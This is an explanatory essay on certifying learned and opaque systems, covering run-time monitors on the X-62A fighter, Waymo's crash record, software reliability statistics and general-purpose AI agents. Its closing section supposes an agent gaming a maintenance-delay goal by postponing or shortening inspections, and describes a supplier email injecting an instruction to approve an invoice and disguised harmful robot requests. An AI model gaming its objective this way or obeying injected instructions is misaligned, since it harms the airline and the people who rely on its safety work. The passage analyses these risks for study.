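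Developers can fairly reply that conventional Level A software has no measured failure rate either, so an authority that demanded one of a network would be holding it to a stricter standard. But conventional software has traceability, and engineers can read the code when something goes wrong. A network lacks both, so the tests have to supply more of the evidence. Mathematical proofs like those for the drone networks can't yet provide the missing evidence, because nobody has an exact description of every image that contains a runway.

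A designer can also make the aircraft depend less on the network, for example by comparing its output with satellite navigation. If the network misled the pilot on one approach in a thousand and the satellite system on one in 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would be wrong on one approach in 100 million. Independence would need careful checking, because a wrong runway position in a shared database could mislead both systems, and Daedalean's planned check on operating conditions takes a rough position from satellite and inertial sensors. EASA does not lower the assurance level of a learned component merely because it is a small part of a larger system. The designer has to show that the rest of the system would catch the component's error. This is easier when a simple run-time monitor can enforce a limit, such as a minimum height, than when the monitor has to check whether the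 strip ahead is a runway.

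## The X-62A: a learned pilot inside fixed limits

When the US Air Force let learned agents (programs that choose their own actions) fly a fighter jet in mock combat, it relied on simple monitors to enforce fixed limits. The jet was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School had used to test experimental flight controls for more than two decades.

### From simulated dogfights to real ones

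Developers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, using trial and error in a simulator. The work was part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2019. In August 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). But Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the early agents had not learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

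In December 2022, four developers flew their agents on the X-62A against simulated opponents. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) counts 12 flights that month, shared with a second programme whose agents fought at longer range. DARPA reported no major problems, though some results differed from the simulations. More flights followed in April 2023. For two weeks that September, the agents fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

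Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents, and they never had to take over. The Air Force and DARPA declined to disclose how often the agents won. DARPA's programme manager said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 X-62A flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Kohler also calls the flights the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. NASA had flown neural networks on an F-15 years earlier, but those only corrected a conventional controller, while the X-62A's agents chose the manoeuvres.

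Twenty-one flights are weak evidence of reliability. The developers kept changing the agents, and even if one agent had flown every flight without a takeover, its true takeover rate could be as high as 13% per flight. The pilots' record also leaves out any occasion when the aircraft's own software disconnected an agent, and neither Kohler nor Defense News gives a number for those.

### More than 200 limits

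The software that could disconnect an agent dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that it monitors over 200 limits, and that when the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the X-62A's computers in 2022 but did not change the safety trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet said every test had been low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

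This judgement did not depend on how an agent worked, so developers could change the agent without restarting the approval. An official on the longer-range programme told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the team could update its agents from flight data and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness problems.

Conventional software also stood between an experimental program and the control surfaces. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe commanding the same aircraft with a roll rate and a load factor, which is the number of g the aircraft pulls. The existing flight controls then calculated how far to move each surface, so the experimental program didn't have to keep the aircraft stable from moment to moment.

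### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call this general method run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a widely used form of it, the Simplex architecture:

1. A primary controller flies the aircraft. It may be a person, a neural network or anything else that engineers can't fully verify.
2. A verified monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a limit.
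3. If it is, a switch gives control to a verified backup controller, which carries out a simple manoeuvre such as pulling up.

The standards organization ASTM published a version of this for aircraft in 2017 as F3269 and revised it in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It adds a component that checks sensor data before the monitor uses them. Developers must build the monitor, switch and backup to the assurance level the safety assessment requires, but the complex function need not meet the usual aviation standards. One benefit ASTM lists is that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with less rework.

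Developers must also work out where the system protects the aircraft, which is only where the monitor can detect the danger and the backup can recover from it. Suppose the monitor works wherever it has a terrain map, but engineers have verified the backup only at speeds above 150 metres per second. Slower flight over mapped ground is then outside the protected region, and the standard does not allow developers to rely on the system there.

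The established example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014. In this case, the unverified controller is the human pilot. The system acts without the pilot's permission because, as the FAA VAIL Project says of such systems in general, whatever put the aircraft in danger is probably still affecting the pilot.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

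### What the monitor calculates

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, and the backup manoeuvre is a 5 g pull, as on the F-16. About 1 g of that goes into supporting the aircraft's weight, which leaves 4 g to bend its path upwards. The path is then part of a circle with radius

R = V² / 4g = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m

and the height lost before the aircraft is level is

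R × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 1,020 × 0.134 ≈ 137 m

or about 140 metres. This is a slight overestimate, because gravity pulls less directly against the turn while the nose is down. The equations that Singletary and colleagues used, which treat the aircraft as a single point, give 134 metres.

Until the pull starts, the aircraft descends at 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres per second. If detecting the danger, rolling the wings level and building up to 5 g add the equivalent of two seconds of delay, the recovery needs about 340 metres in all. The monitor compares that figure with the aircraft's height above the ground ahead, and recalculates it as the dive changes. In a 60-degree dive at 300 metres per second, the pull alone takes about 1,150 metres, and each second of delay adds another 260.

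The calculation needs the aircraft's speed, dive angle, height and ability to pull 5 g, along with a terrain map. Because the result doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, the same monitor works for a pilot who has fainted and for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

The X-62A therefore weakens the first condition of the argument about autopilots, that the control law be analyzable. The Air Force needed an analyzable control law for the software that could overrule the agent, but not for the agent itself. The physical model remained essential because the monitor uses it to predict the recovery.

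### When the method works

First, a computer has to be able to measure the danger. It can measure height and speed, but other hazards require more judgement about the situation. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, argues that checking an action is much easier than choosing it, since there are explicit rules for things like when the wheels should be down. But the monitor still has to recognise unambiguously which situation the aircraft is in. A dogfight is open-ended, but there is a short list of measurable ways it can destroy the aircraft. It is much less clear whether anyone could write such a list for open-ended tasks in general.

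There must also be a safe fallback. A car can often stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its fallback might be to climb or circle in clear air.

Finally, there must be enough time to reach that fallback. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. A monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still succeed, rather than wait for a limit to be broken. In the nose-to-nose passes, if the two aircraft closed on each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a 2,000-foot gap would have disappeared in just over a second. If they had been on a collision course, a monitor would have had to act well before they were that close.

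### False alarms

A monitor that acts too early interferes with the pilot, who may stop using it. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers decided from the results that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 150 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, so the pull-up should start between 340 and 490 metres. A monitor set to the middle of that range, 415 metres, can tolerate a combined map and sensor error of 75 metres either way. If the error could be larger, no setting would rule out both late and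 unnecessary recoveries.

Rushby warns that false alarms are dangerous as well as annoying. MCAS, which acted on a false reading, is a clear example. ASTM's check on incoming data addresses this risk. Auto GCAS also does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery. But an aircraft with a failed sensor then loses its protection against hitting the ground.

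### Several limits at once

Singletary and colleagues tested a way to enforce several limits together, on five X-62A flights in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level U-turn immediately, and finds the smallest margin it would have to any limit. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

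Here h is the smallest margin and β sets how early the software intervenes. If the margin is measured in seconds and β is 1, the backup's share is below 1% with five seconds left, 37% with one second left, and 100% at the limit. The pilot feels a gradual change instead of the abrupt switch in Simplex.

A human pilot tried to break limits on g, altitude and position, alone and in combination, and Singletary and colleagues report that the system enforcing those limits succeeded at all 14 test points. The measured load factor still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, although their equations predict no overshoot. This shows that a proof about the model does not hold exactly for the aircraft.

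An escape from the nearest limit can still violate another. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, a level U-turn is about 4.7 kilometres wide. If airspace is forbidden ahead and 4 kilometres to each side, an aircraft making this turn would avoid the zone ahead but enter one at the side. Engineers would need a different backup, or a monitor that acts before the aircraft enters such a corridor.

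Limits can also conflict. Suppose damage has left a wing that should bear no more than 2 g. Pulling out of the 30-degree dive would then take about 550 metres of height, even if the pull-up began immediately. At 400 metres, the aircraft can't stay within both the wing limit and the height limit. Overloading the wing is clearly the better risk here, but the choice is harder if pulling up would put the aircraft in the path of another.

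ASTM's approach uses a component called an arbitrator to select one response when monitors disagree, following priorities such as choosing the recovery with the lowest risk. This guarantees that the aircraft receives a single command, but engineers still have to decide in advance which risk is lowest for every combination they can foresee. The FAA VAIL Project recommends that each safety system handle only one hazard, so these conflicts have to be resolved elsewhere.

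### Experimental flights, not civil approval

The Air Force has since given agents more to do. A Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles at over 100 test points, after billions of simulated missions, in tests the company announced in February 2026. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, had criticised the X-62A as too expensive and slow for the drone fleet the service wants, and noted that its tests lacked real sensors and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed the lack of sensors in April 2026, when agents used live data from an infrared pod to make 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in a parallel programme that month, the school tested another developer's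 agent and additional rules to keep aircraft within limits that users set.

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control.

The Air Force accepted the risk for its own test aircraft without civil certification. Trained pilots were on board, and a safety trip ends by giving one of them the controls. An aircraft without a pilot would need a backup that could fly it to a safe landing. ASTM offered its standard as a possible route to approval for complex functions, but noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones that contain them.

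Civil probability targets would also be hard to reach. By an argument that Rushby outlines, engineers can combine the reliability of the complex system with their confidence that the monitor is free of faults. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 flight hours, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a fault that would make it useless. The estimated rate of unprotected failures is then

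10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is 10,000 times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure on an airliner. Better evidence about the monitor would lower the figure, but reaching 10⁻⁹ with this agent would require no more than a one-in-a-million chance of such a fault. The agent's own reliability therefore still matters, and ASTM tells designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well.

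## Human pilots and driverless cars: approval by record of performance

Authorities license people to fly even though nobody can derive a pilot's behaviour from the workings of the brain, so approval does not always require an analyzable control law. Pilots are opaque in the same sense as neural networks, yet airlines give them more authority than any autopilot. Pilots also keep learning in service, which the FAA still treats as a research problem for AI.

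### What a pilot's licence rests on

In the United States, an airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flight time and a medical certificate, and must pass a written examination and a flight test. Each type of large aircraft requires a separate qualification. New airline pilots first carry passengers while supervised by an experienced pilot. After that, airlines regularly retest them in simulators, and doctors re-examine them every six or twelve months, depending on age and rank. Two pilots fly together, so one can catch the other's mistakes or take over if the other falls ill.

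Logged hours are weak evidence by themselves. If a pilot has flown 1,500 hours without a serious accident, we can conclude from the rule of three only that the pilot's serious accident rate is probably below one per 500 hours, and no airline could tolerate a rate as high as that limit. A flight test lasts a few hours and covers a handful of emergencies.

These checks are informative because examiners already know much about people. A candidate who handles an engine failure on a clear morning will probably manage one at another airport in rain. Examiners can't infer this as easily about a neural network, as Daedalean's results on unfamiliar runways showed.

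The decision also openly involves judgement. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, describe how the US Navy qualifies its pilots. Each must log a minimum number of hours and show competence in the procedures, but the commanding officer withholds full qualification until the pilot has earned trust to make decisions in unplanned situations. Costello and colleagues call this a "trust process".

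### Examining a machine like a pilot

If authorities can approve people this way, they might approve autonomous systems the same way. Costello and colleagues consider the idea that such a system should first show that it can perform like a qualified pilot. They examined test flights of a UH-1 helicopter whose software chose its own landing spots on unprepared ground, and judged its choices by the checklist Navy and Marine Corps pilots use: size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power.

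The software built a three-dimensional picture of the ground with lidar, looked for a clear area, estimated the wind from the helicopter's drift and turned the nose into it before landing. It completed the mission under controlled conditions, but Costello and colleagues concluded that it lacked a pilot's judgement in conditions its programmers had not anticipated, such as unfamiliar obstacles or several malfunctions at once. The flights also left parts of the checklist untested, because elevation hardly mattered at the test sites and the helicopter always had more power than it needed.

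The proposal to examine software like a pilot would let the software make its own choices only within limits based on the checklist, and would have it return to known behaviour at the edge of those limits. It therefore relied on a monitor that engineers could verify, similar to the X-62A's safety trips.

One objection to the licensing model is that a test only samples behaviour, and people can predict a human's untested behaviour far better than a neural network's. Pilots get tired, fixate on one problem or misread an instrument, so airlines have duty limits, checklists and second pilots. These predictions can be wrong, as when Boeing misjudged how crews would respond to MCAS. But nobody has comparable experience of how a new neural network fails, and it may make a mistake that no examiner would think to test for.

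Copies of a program also share their faults. Suppose a pilot misreads a certain situation once in 1,000 flights and the other pilot makes the same mistake just as often. If their mistakes are independent, both go wrong on one flight in a million. Two copies of the same network with the same input both go wrong on one flight in 1,000, so the second copy adds no protection. (Real pilots aren't fully independent either, because they share training and see the same instruments.)

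The FAA rejects the comparison with people in its roadmap, where one principle is "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." Its first reason is that when software takes over a pilot's task, the software's designers become responsible for that task, and language that personifies AI obscures this. Its second is that pilots must understand how their equipment malfunctions, and AI does not malfunction as people do. The FAA says AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot". This principle would allow a demanding performance test, but not treating a pass as equivalent to a pilot's licence.

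Rushby starts from the work that needs doing. If one pilot is to sleep on a long flight while the other flies, the equipment has to do much of the sleeping pilot's job, including handling the radio, changing the route for weather and checking the other pilot's actions. In an emergency, the pilot who is flying may be fixed on a wrong explanation, so the system would need a model of what that pilot believes to give a useful correction. It would also have to accept correction when the pilot is right. Rushby and the FAA disagree mainly about language, since the FAA could accept all of these as functions of a machine, but these functions are much harder to specify and test than holding an altitude.

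One advantage of identical copies of a program is that a mile driven by one is evidence about every copy running the same version in similar conditions, whereas a flight test is evidence about only one person. A company with thousands of vehicles can collect more experience in a month than a person could in many lifetimes.

### Where Waymo's cars may drive

Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, and rely heavily on neural networks to recognise other road users, predict their movements and plan a path. Nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole system from the networks' weights. In an unusual situation, a car can request information from a person at a remote centre.

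No US agency certifies driverless-car software in advance as the FAA certifies an autopilot. Carmakers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, and some states, including California, require permits for driverless operation. Waymo uses its own tests and a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Waymo describes its crash record as a check on that process after deployment, so it does not release software based on the record alone.

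Waymo has expanded its operating domain in steps. Its service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. The cars can do all the driving, but only under certain conditions. Analysts caution that they use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities in Waymo's analysis has much snow. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, Waymo had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

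### The record on injuries

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it analysed. The company compared their crashes, including those that were not their fault, with the crashes of people driving in the same areas, also counted regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
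| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, but they had about 182. Random variation in a count of 182 is roughly 15% either way, so if the human figure is right, the true reduction is very likely between 79% and 85%. The cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Three is a small count, but even if Waymo's expected number was nine and it had fewer by chance, the reduction would still be about 85%.

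The human figure is uncertain, partly because many people never report a crash to the police. Waymo assumed that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raised the human injury rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The company also weighted the comparison towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacked the data to adjust for time of day.

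Waymo's reduction in injury rate relative to human drivers varies between cities mostly because the human benchmark varies. Waymo's own rate differed modestly, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rates were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

The size of Waymo's reduction in crashes also varies by type. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, but a car can't do much about a driver who hits it from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 reports of driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

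### Independent checks

The insurance institute used a stricter definition of a crash. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because driverless-car companies also report scrapes that most people would ignore. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

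That is a reduction of 68%, and for injury crashes alone IIHS found 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Only the analysis was independent, because the researchers used crash reports filed by the companies and mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. No other company disclosed its driverless mileage, so the institute could not calculate rates for them. Its president, David Harkey, said the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

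Insurance claims are a further check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Waymo collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it was not fully independent.

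All these figures pool many versions of the software. If each version were treated as a new driver, its record would have to start from zero. Still, the improvement has been fairly stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% lower injury-crash rate over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% it reports over nearly forty times that distance. Waymo's process for changing its software has therefore not greatly reduced the improvement, at least on the streets in the analysis.

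### Three cars in one construction closure

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the same week, another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department called the freeway operations an imminent hazard because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May.

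Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market, although the order covers only California. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in the state.

The company's 82% figure is consistent with the department's decision. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because, the company says, it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Even a very long record on city streets gives little information about a closed freeway lane, where traffic is faster and workers may stand just behind the cones. The department also acted before there were enough crashes to calculate a rate. Three cars making the same error in one place suggested a fault in their shared software, which an earlier correction had apparently failed to remove.

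Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin, and the company finished installing a software fix across its fleet on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began examining a year later whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix was installed. The fix may still have helped, since the fleet was growing and the later period may have been much longer. A company can send a correction to every car at once without knowing whether it has changed the cars' behaviour in every relevant situation.

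After Qantas Flight 72, Airbus had an explicit algorithm to correct. Engineers can train a learned driving system on more examples of construction zones, or write a rule that forbids entering them, but the car must still recognise the zones.

### Too few miles to measure deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national death rate shows why. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026, so at that rate the expected number over Waymo's distance is

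271.3 million × 1.02 / 100 million ≈ 2.8 deaths

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10, which would give 3.0 deaths. The number of fatal crashes would be slightly lower, because some crashes kill more than one person. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

Even if nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo, the record would fall just short of the usual 95% standard for showing that the cars were safer than people. Ordinary driving over the same distance would be expected to involve 2.8 deaths, but it would involve none about 6% of the time if deaths occurred independently. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 9.4 billion miles, which is 35 times the distance Waymo has analysed.

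With so few expected events, the classification of a single crash can change the result. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). This happened outside the cities and dates of Waymo's analysis, but a similar death within them could count as involving a Waymo even though another driver caused the first impact.

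Other evidence can partly fill the gap. The large fall in serious injuries makes a higher death rate unlikely, because serious and fatal crashes have many causes in common. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations cover only crashes that people caused, they can't measure how often the software would cause fatal crashes of a kind that people rarely cause.

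### One in a billion by testing alone

The aviation target for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is much harder to demonstrate from an operating record. By the rule of three, showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years for one vehicle. Ten thousand vehicles running day and night would need 34 years, and engineers could not change the software in the meantime without weakening the evidence. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles per hour, their 271.3 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. Even with no failures, a record of that length would support a rate of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 220 times the target.

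Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and examined ways around it. One was to plot how quickly engineers find and fix errors and extrapolate the improvement, but this would also require impractically long tests to reach such low rates. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If three versions each failed in one hour out of 1,000, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a billion hours. But experiments had found that programs written separately often fail on the same inputs, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that demonstrating independence at such low rates would take as much testing as the original problem.

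In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much confidence a clean record should give, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Take an observer who begins with no preference among the possible failure rates. After t hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the system will survive another x hours is

t / (t + x)

A system that has run for 100,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 100,000 without failure. Its chance of lasting a billion hours, which Rushby takes as roughly the operational life of all aircraft of one type, is about one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that neither testing nor the other evidence then available could show that software had the extreme reliability sometimes required of it, and that designers should be wary of systems that need such reliability.

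Both papers were about conventional software, so their arguments are not specific to neural networks. Certified autopilots were never tested for 3 billion hours either, and their approval relied on other evidence.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Later work by Strigini, Littlewood and colleagues, which Rushby summarises, puts that other evidence into the calculation. Let p be the probability that a program contains no dangerous fault, judged from its requirements, design and code, and let q be its chance of failing in any one hour if it does have a fault. Then

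chance of surviving n hours = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If careful development justifies a p of 0.9, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously, even over a billion hours. This is far better than one in 10,000, but it isn't enough for an authority that approves many designs, because the authority would expect one in ten aircraft types to have a dangerous fault.

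Experience in service can deal with much of the remaining risk. Suppose a program has a 90% probability of being fault-free, and a faulty version would fail about once in a million hours. After 3 million hours without a failure, the probability that the program is fault-free rises to 99.4%. If a faulty version would fail only once in a billion hours, the same experience would barely change the probability, but the fault would also be unlikely to cause a failure soon.

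Nobody knows q in practice, so the researchers calculated the result under the least favourable assumptions about it. With p above 0.9, the second term still contributes usefully as long as the failure-free hours so far exceed a tenth of the total hours to be covered. An aircraft type with slightly more than 100,000 hours of tests could be cleared for its first million hours, then use that record to be cleared for its first 10 million, and reach a billion after two more steps. New types enter service in small numbers anyway, and if a fault appears, the authority can ground them while engineers fix it.

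Waymo's expansion looks much like this, with each city and each million miles supporting the next. But the calculation assumes that later hours resemble earlier ones, and the move to freeways changed the conditions. It also needs a value for p, the probability that the software has no dangerous fault. Conventional developers can argue for a value from explicit requirements and an inspectable design, but Rushby points out that machine learning offers only training data in their place. Waymo's simulations and safety case are evidence too, but it is unclear how anyone would derive p from them. If p is zero, only the record of performance is left, and it will always be too short for the rarest failures.

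## General-purpose AI models: no fixed task and no complete specification

Waymo's software is opaque, but it has a defined task, which is to drive passengers along mapped roads. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no fixed task. People use the same model to write programs, answer medical questions and control robots. Engineers call such a model an agent when they connect it to tools, such as email or a company's databases, and let it take many steps by itself.

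### An agent in the maintenance office

Suppose an airline gives an agent access to its maintenance records, email and ordering system, and asks it to reduce the delays that maintenance causes.

EASA can specify to the metre where the wheels may touch down in an automatic landing. The airline's request has no equivalent specification. Delays would fall if the agent ordered spare parts earlier, but also if it postponed inspections. If the manager forbade postponing inspections, the agent might shorten them instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that a measure that tracks what people want in ordinary circumstances can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Some requests, such as a sum or a mathematical proof, have a checkable answer, but most office work doesn't. Two competent managers could disagree about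 whether the agent's plan was good.

The inputs have no limits either. The drone networks took five numbers, and the full ACAS X problem had about ten million states. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible messages 1,000 tokens long, or about a page and a half, is

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but nobody has a distribution for the rest that an authority would accept as it accepts a wind model. People also write some messages to cause trouble, whereas gusts of wind are not aimed at an autopilot's weaknesses. A supplier's email could, for example, instruct the agent to approve an invoice. Google DeepMind has tested for a related weakness with hundreds of requests to robots that were harmful but disguised as normal. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared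 with 82% for an earlier robotics model, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. If every new attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of getting through within 138 attempts, and could then reuse whatever worked.

The agent's environment consists mostly of people and other software, which react to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around driverless cars after getting used to them, which would make earlier safety figures less reliable. In the maintenance office, mechanics might stop checking the agent's schedules after a month without mistakes.

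The agent has no analyzable control law, because nobody can derive its plans from the model's weights. Its behaviour can also change while the weights stay frozen, because it can write notes and use them later. In a robot test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then used them in ten new scenes. An agent that has frozen weights but keeps adding to its notes falls between the FAA's categories of learned and learning AI, so an approval would have to cover the notes or forbid them.

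### What robot success rates measure

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave the models it was testing control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. Each of the ten tasks had a stated criterion, which is part of what the maintenance office lacks. For making coffee, at least 150 ml of water had to pass through the filter, with no more than 5% spilled.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. It succeeded in only 21 of the other 60. Every model succeeded at the walking task every time, but none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

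*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model built specifically to turn images and instructions into robot movements. In a trial on two Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, while a second model tracked the workflow. The company reported a 96% success rate, but 凤凰网科技 notes that it did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial.

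Both models have been tested on other tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF ran GPT-6.2 Astra on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives the laboratory figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5.

| Model | Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated humanoid | Ten household and industrial tasks | 61% |
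| GPT-6.2 Astra | Real, two arms | Sixteen manipulation tasks | 41% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, with a second model | Real humanoid | Sorting brackets on a production line | 96% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Real | Closing a toolbox | 93% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Real | Taking down a hanging cup | 75% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Real | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 52% |

The specialised model's results range over 44 percentage points, more than the 35 points between the headline figures of 61% and 96%, so those figures are weak evidence of which model is more reliable. It is also unclear whether 96% is the rate per bracket or per container. If a container holds ten brackets, a 96% rate per bracket would mean that only about 66% of containers are right, while a 96% rate per container would require the robot to place about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

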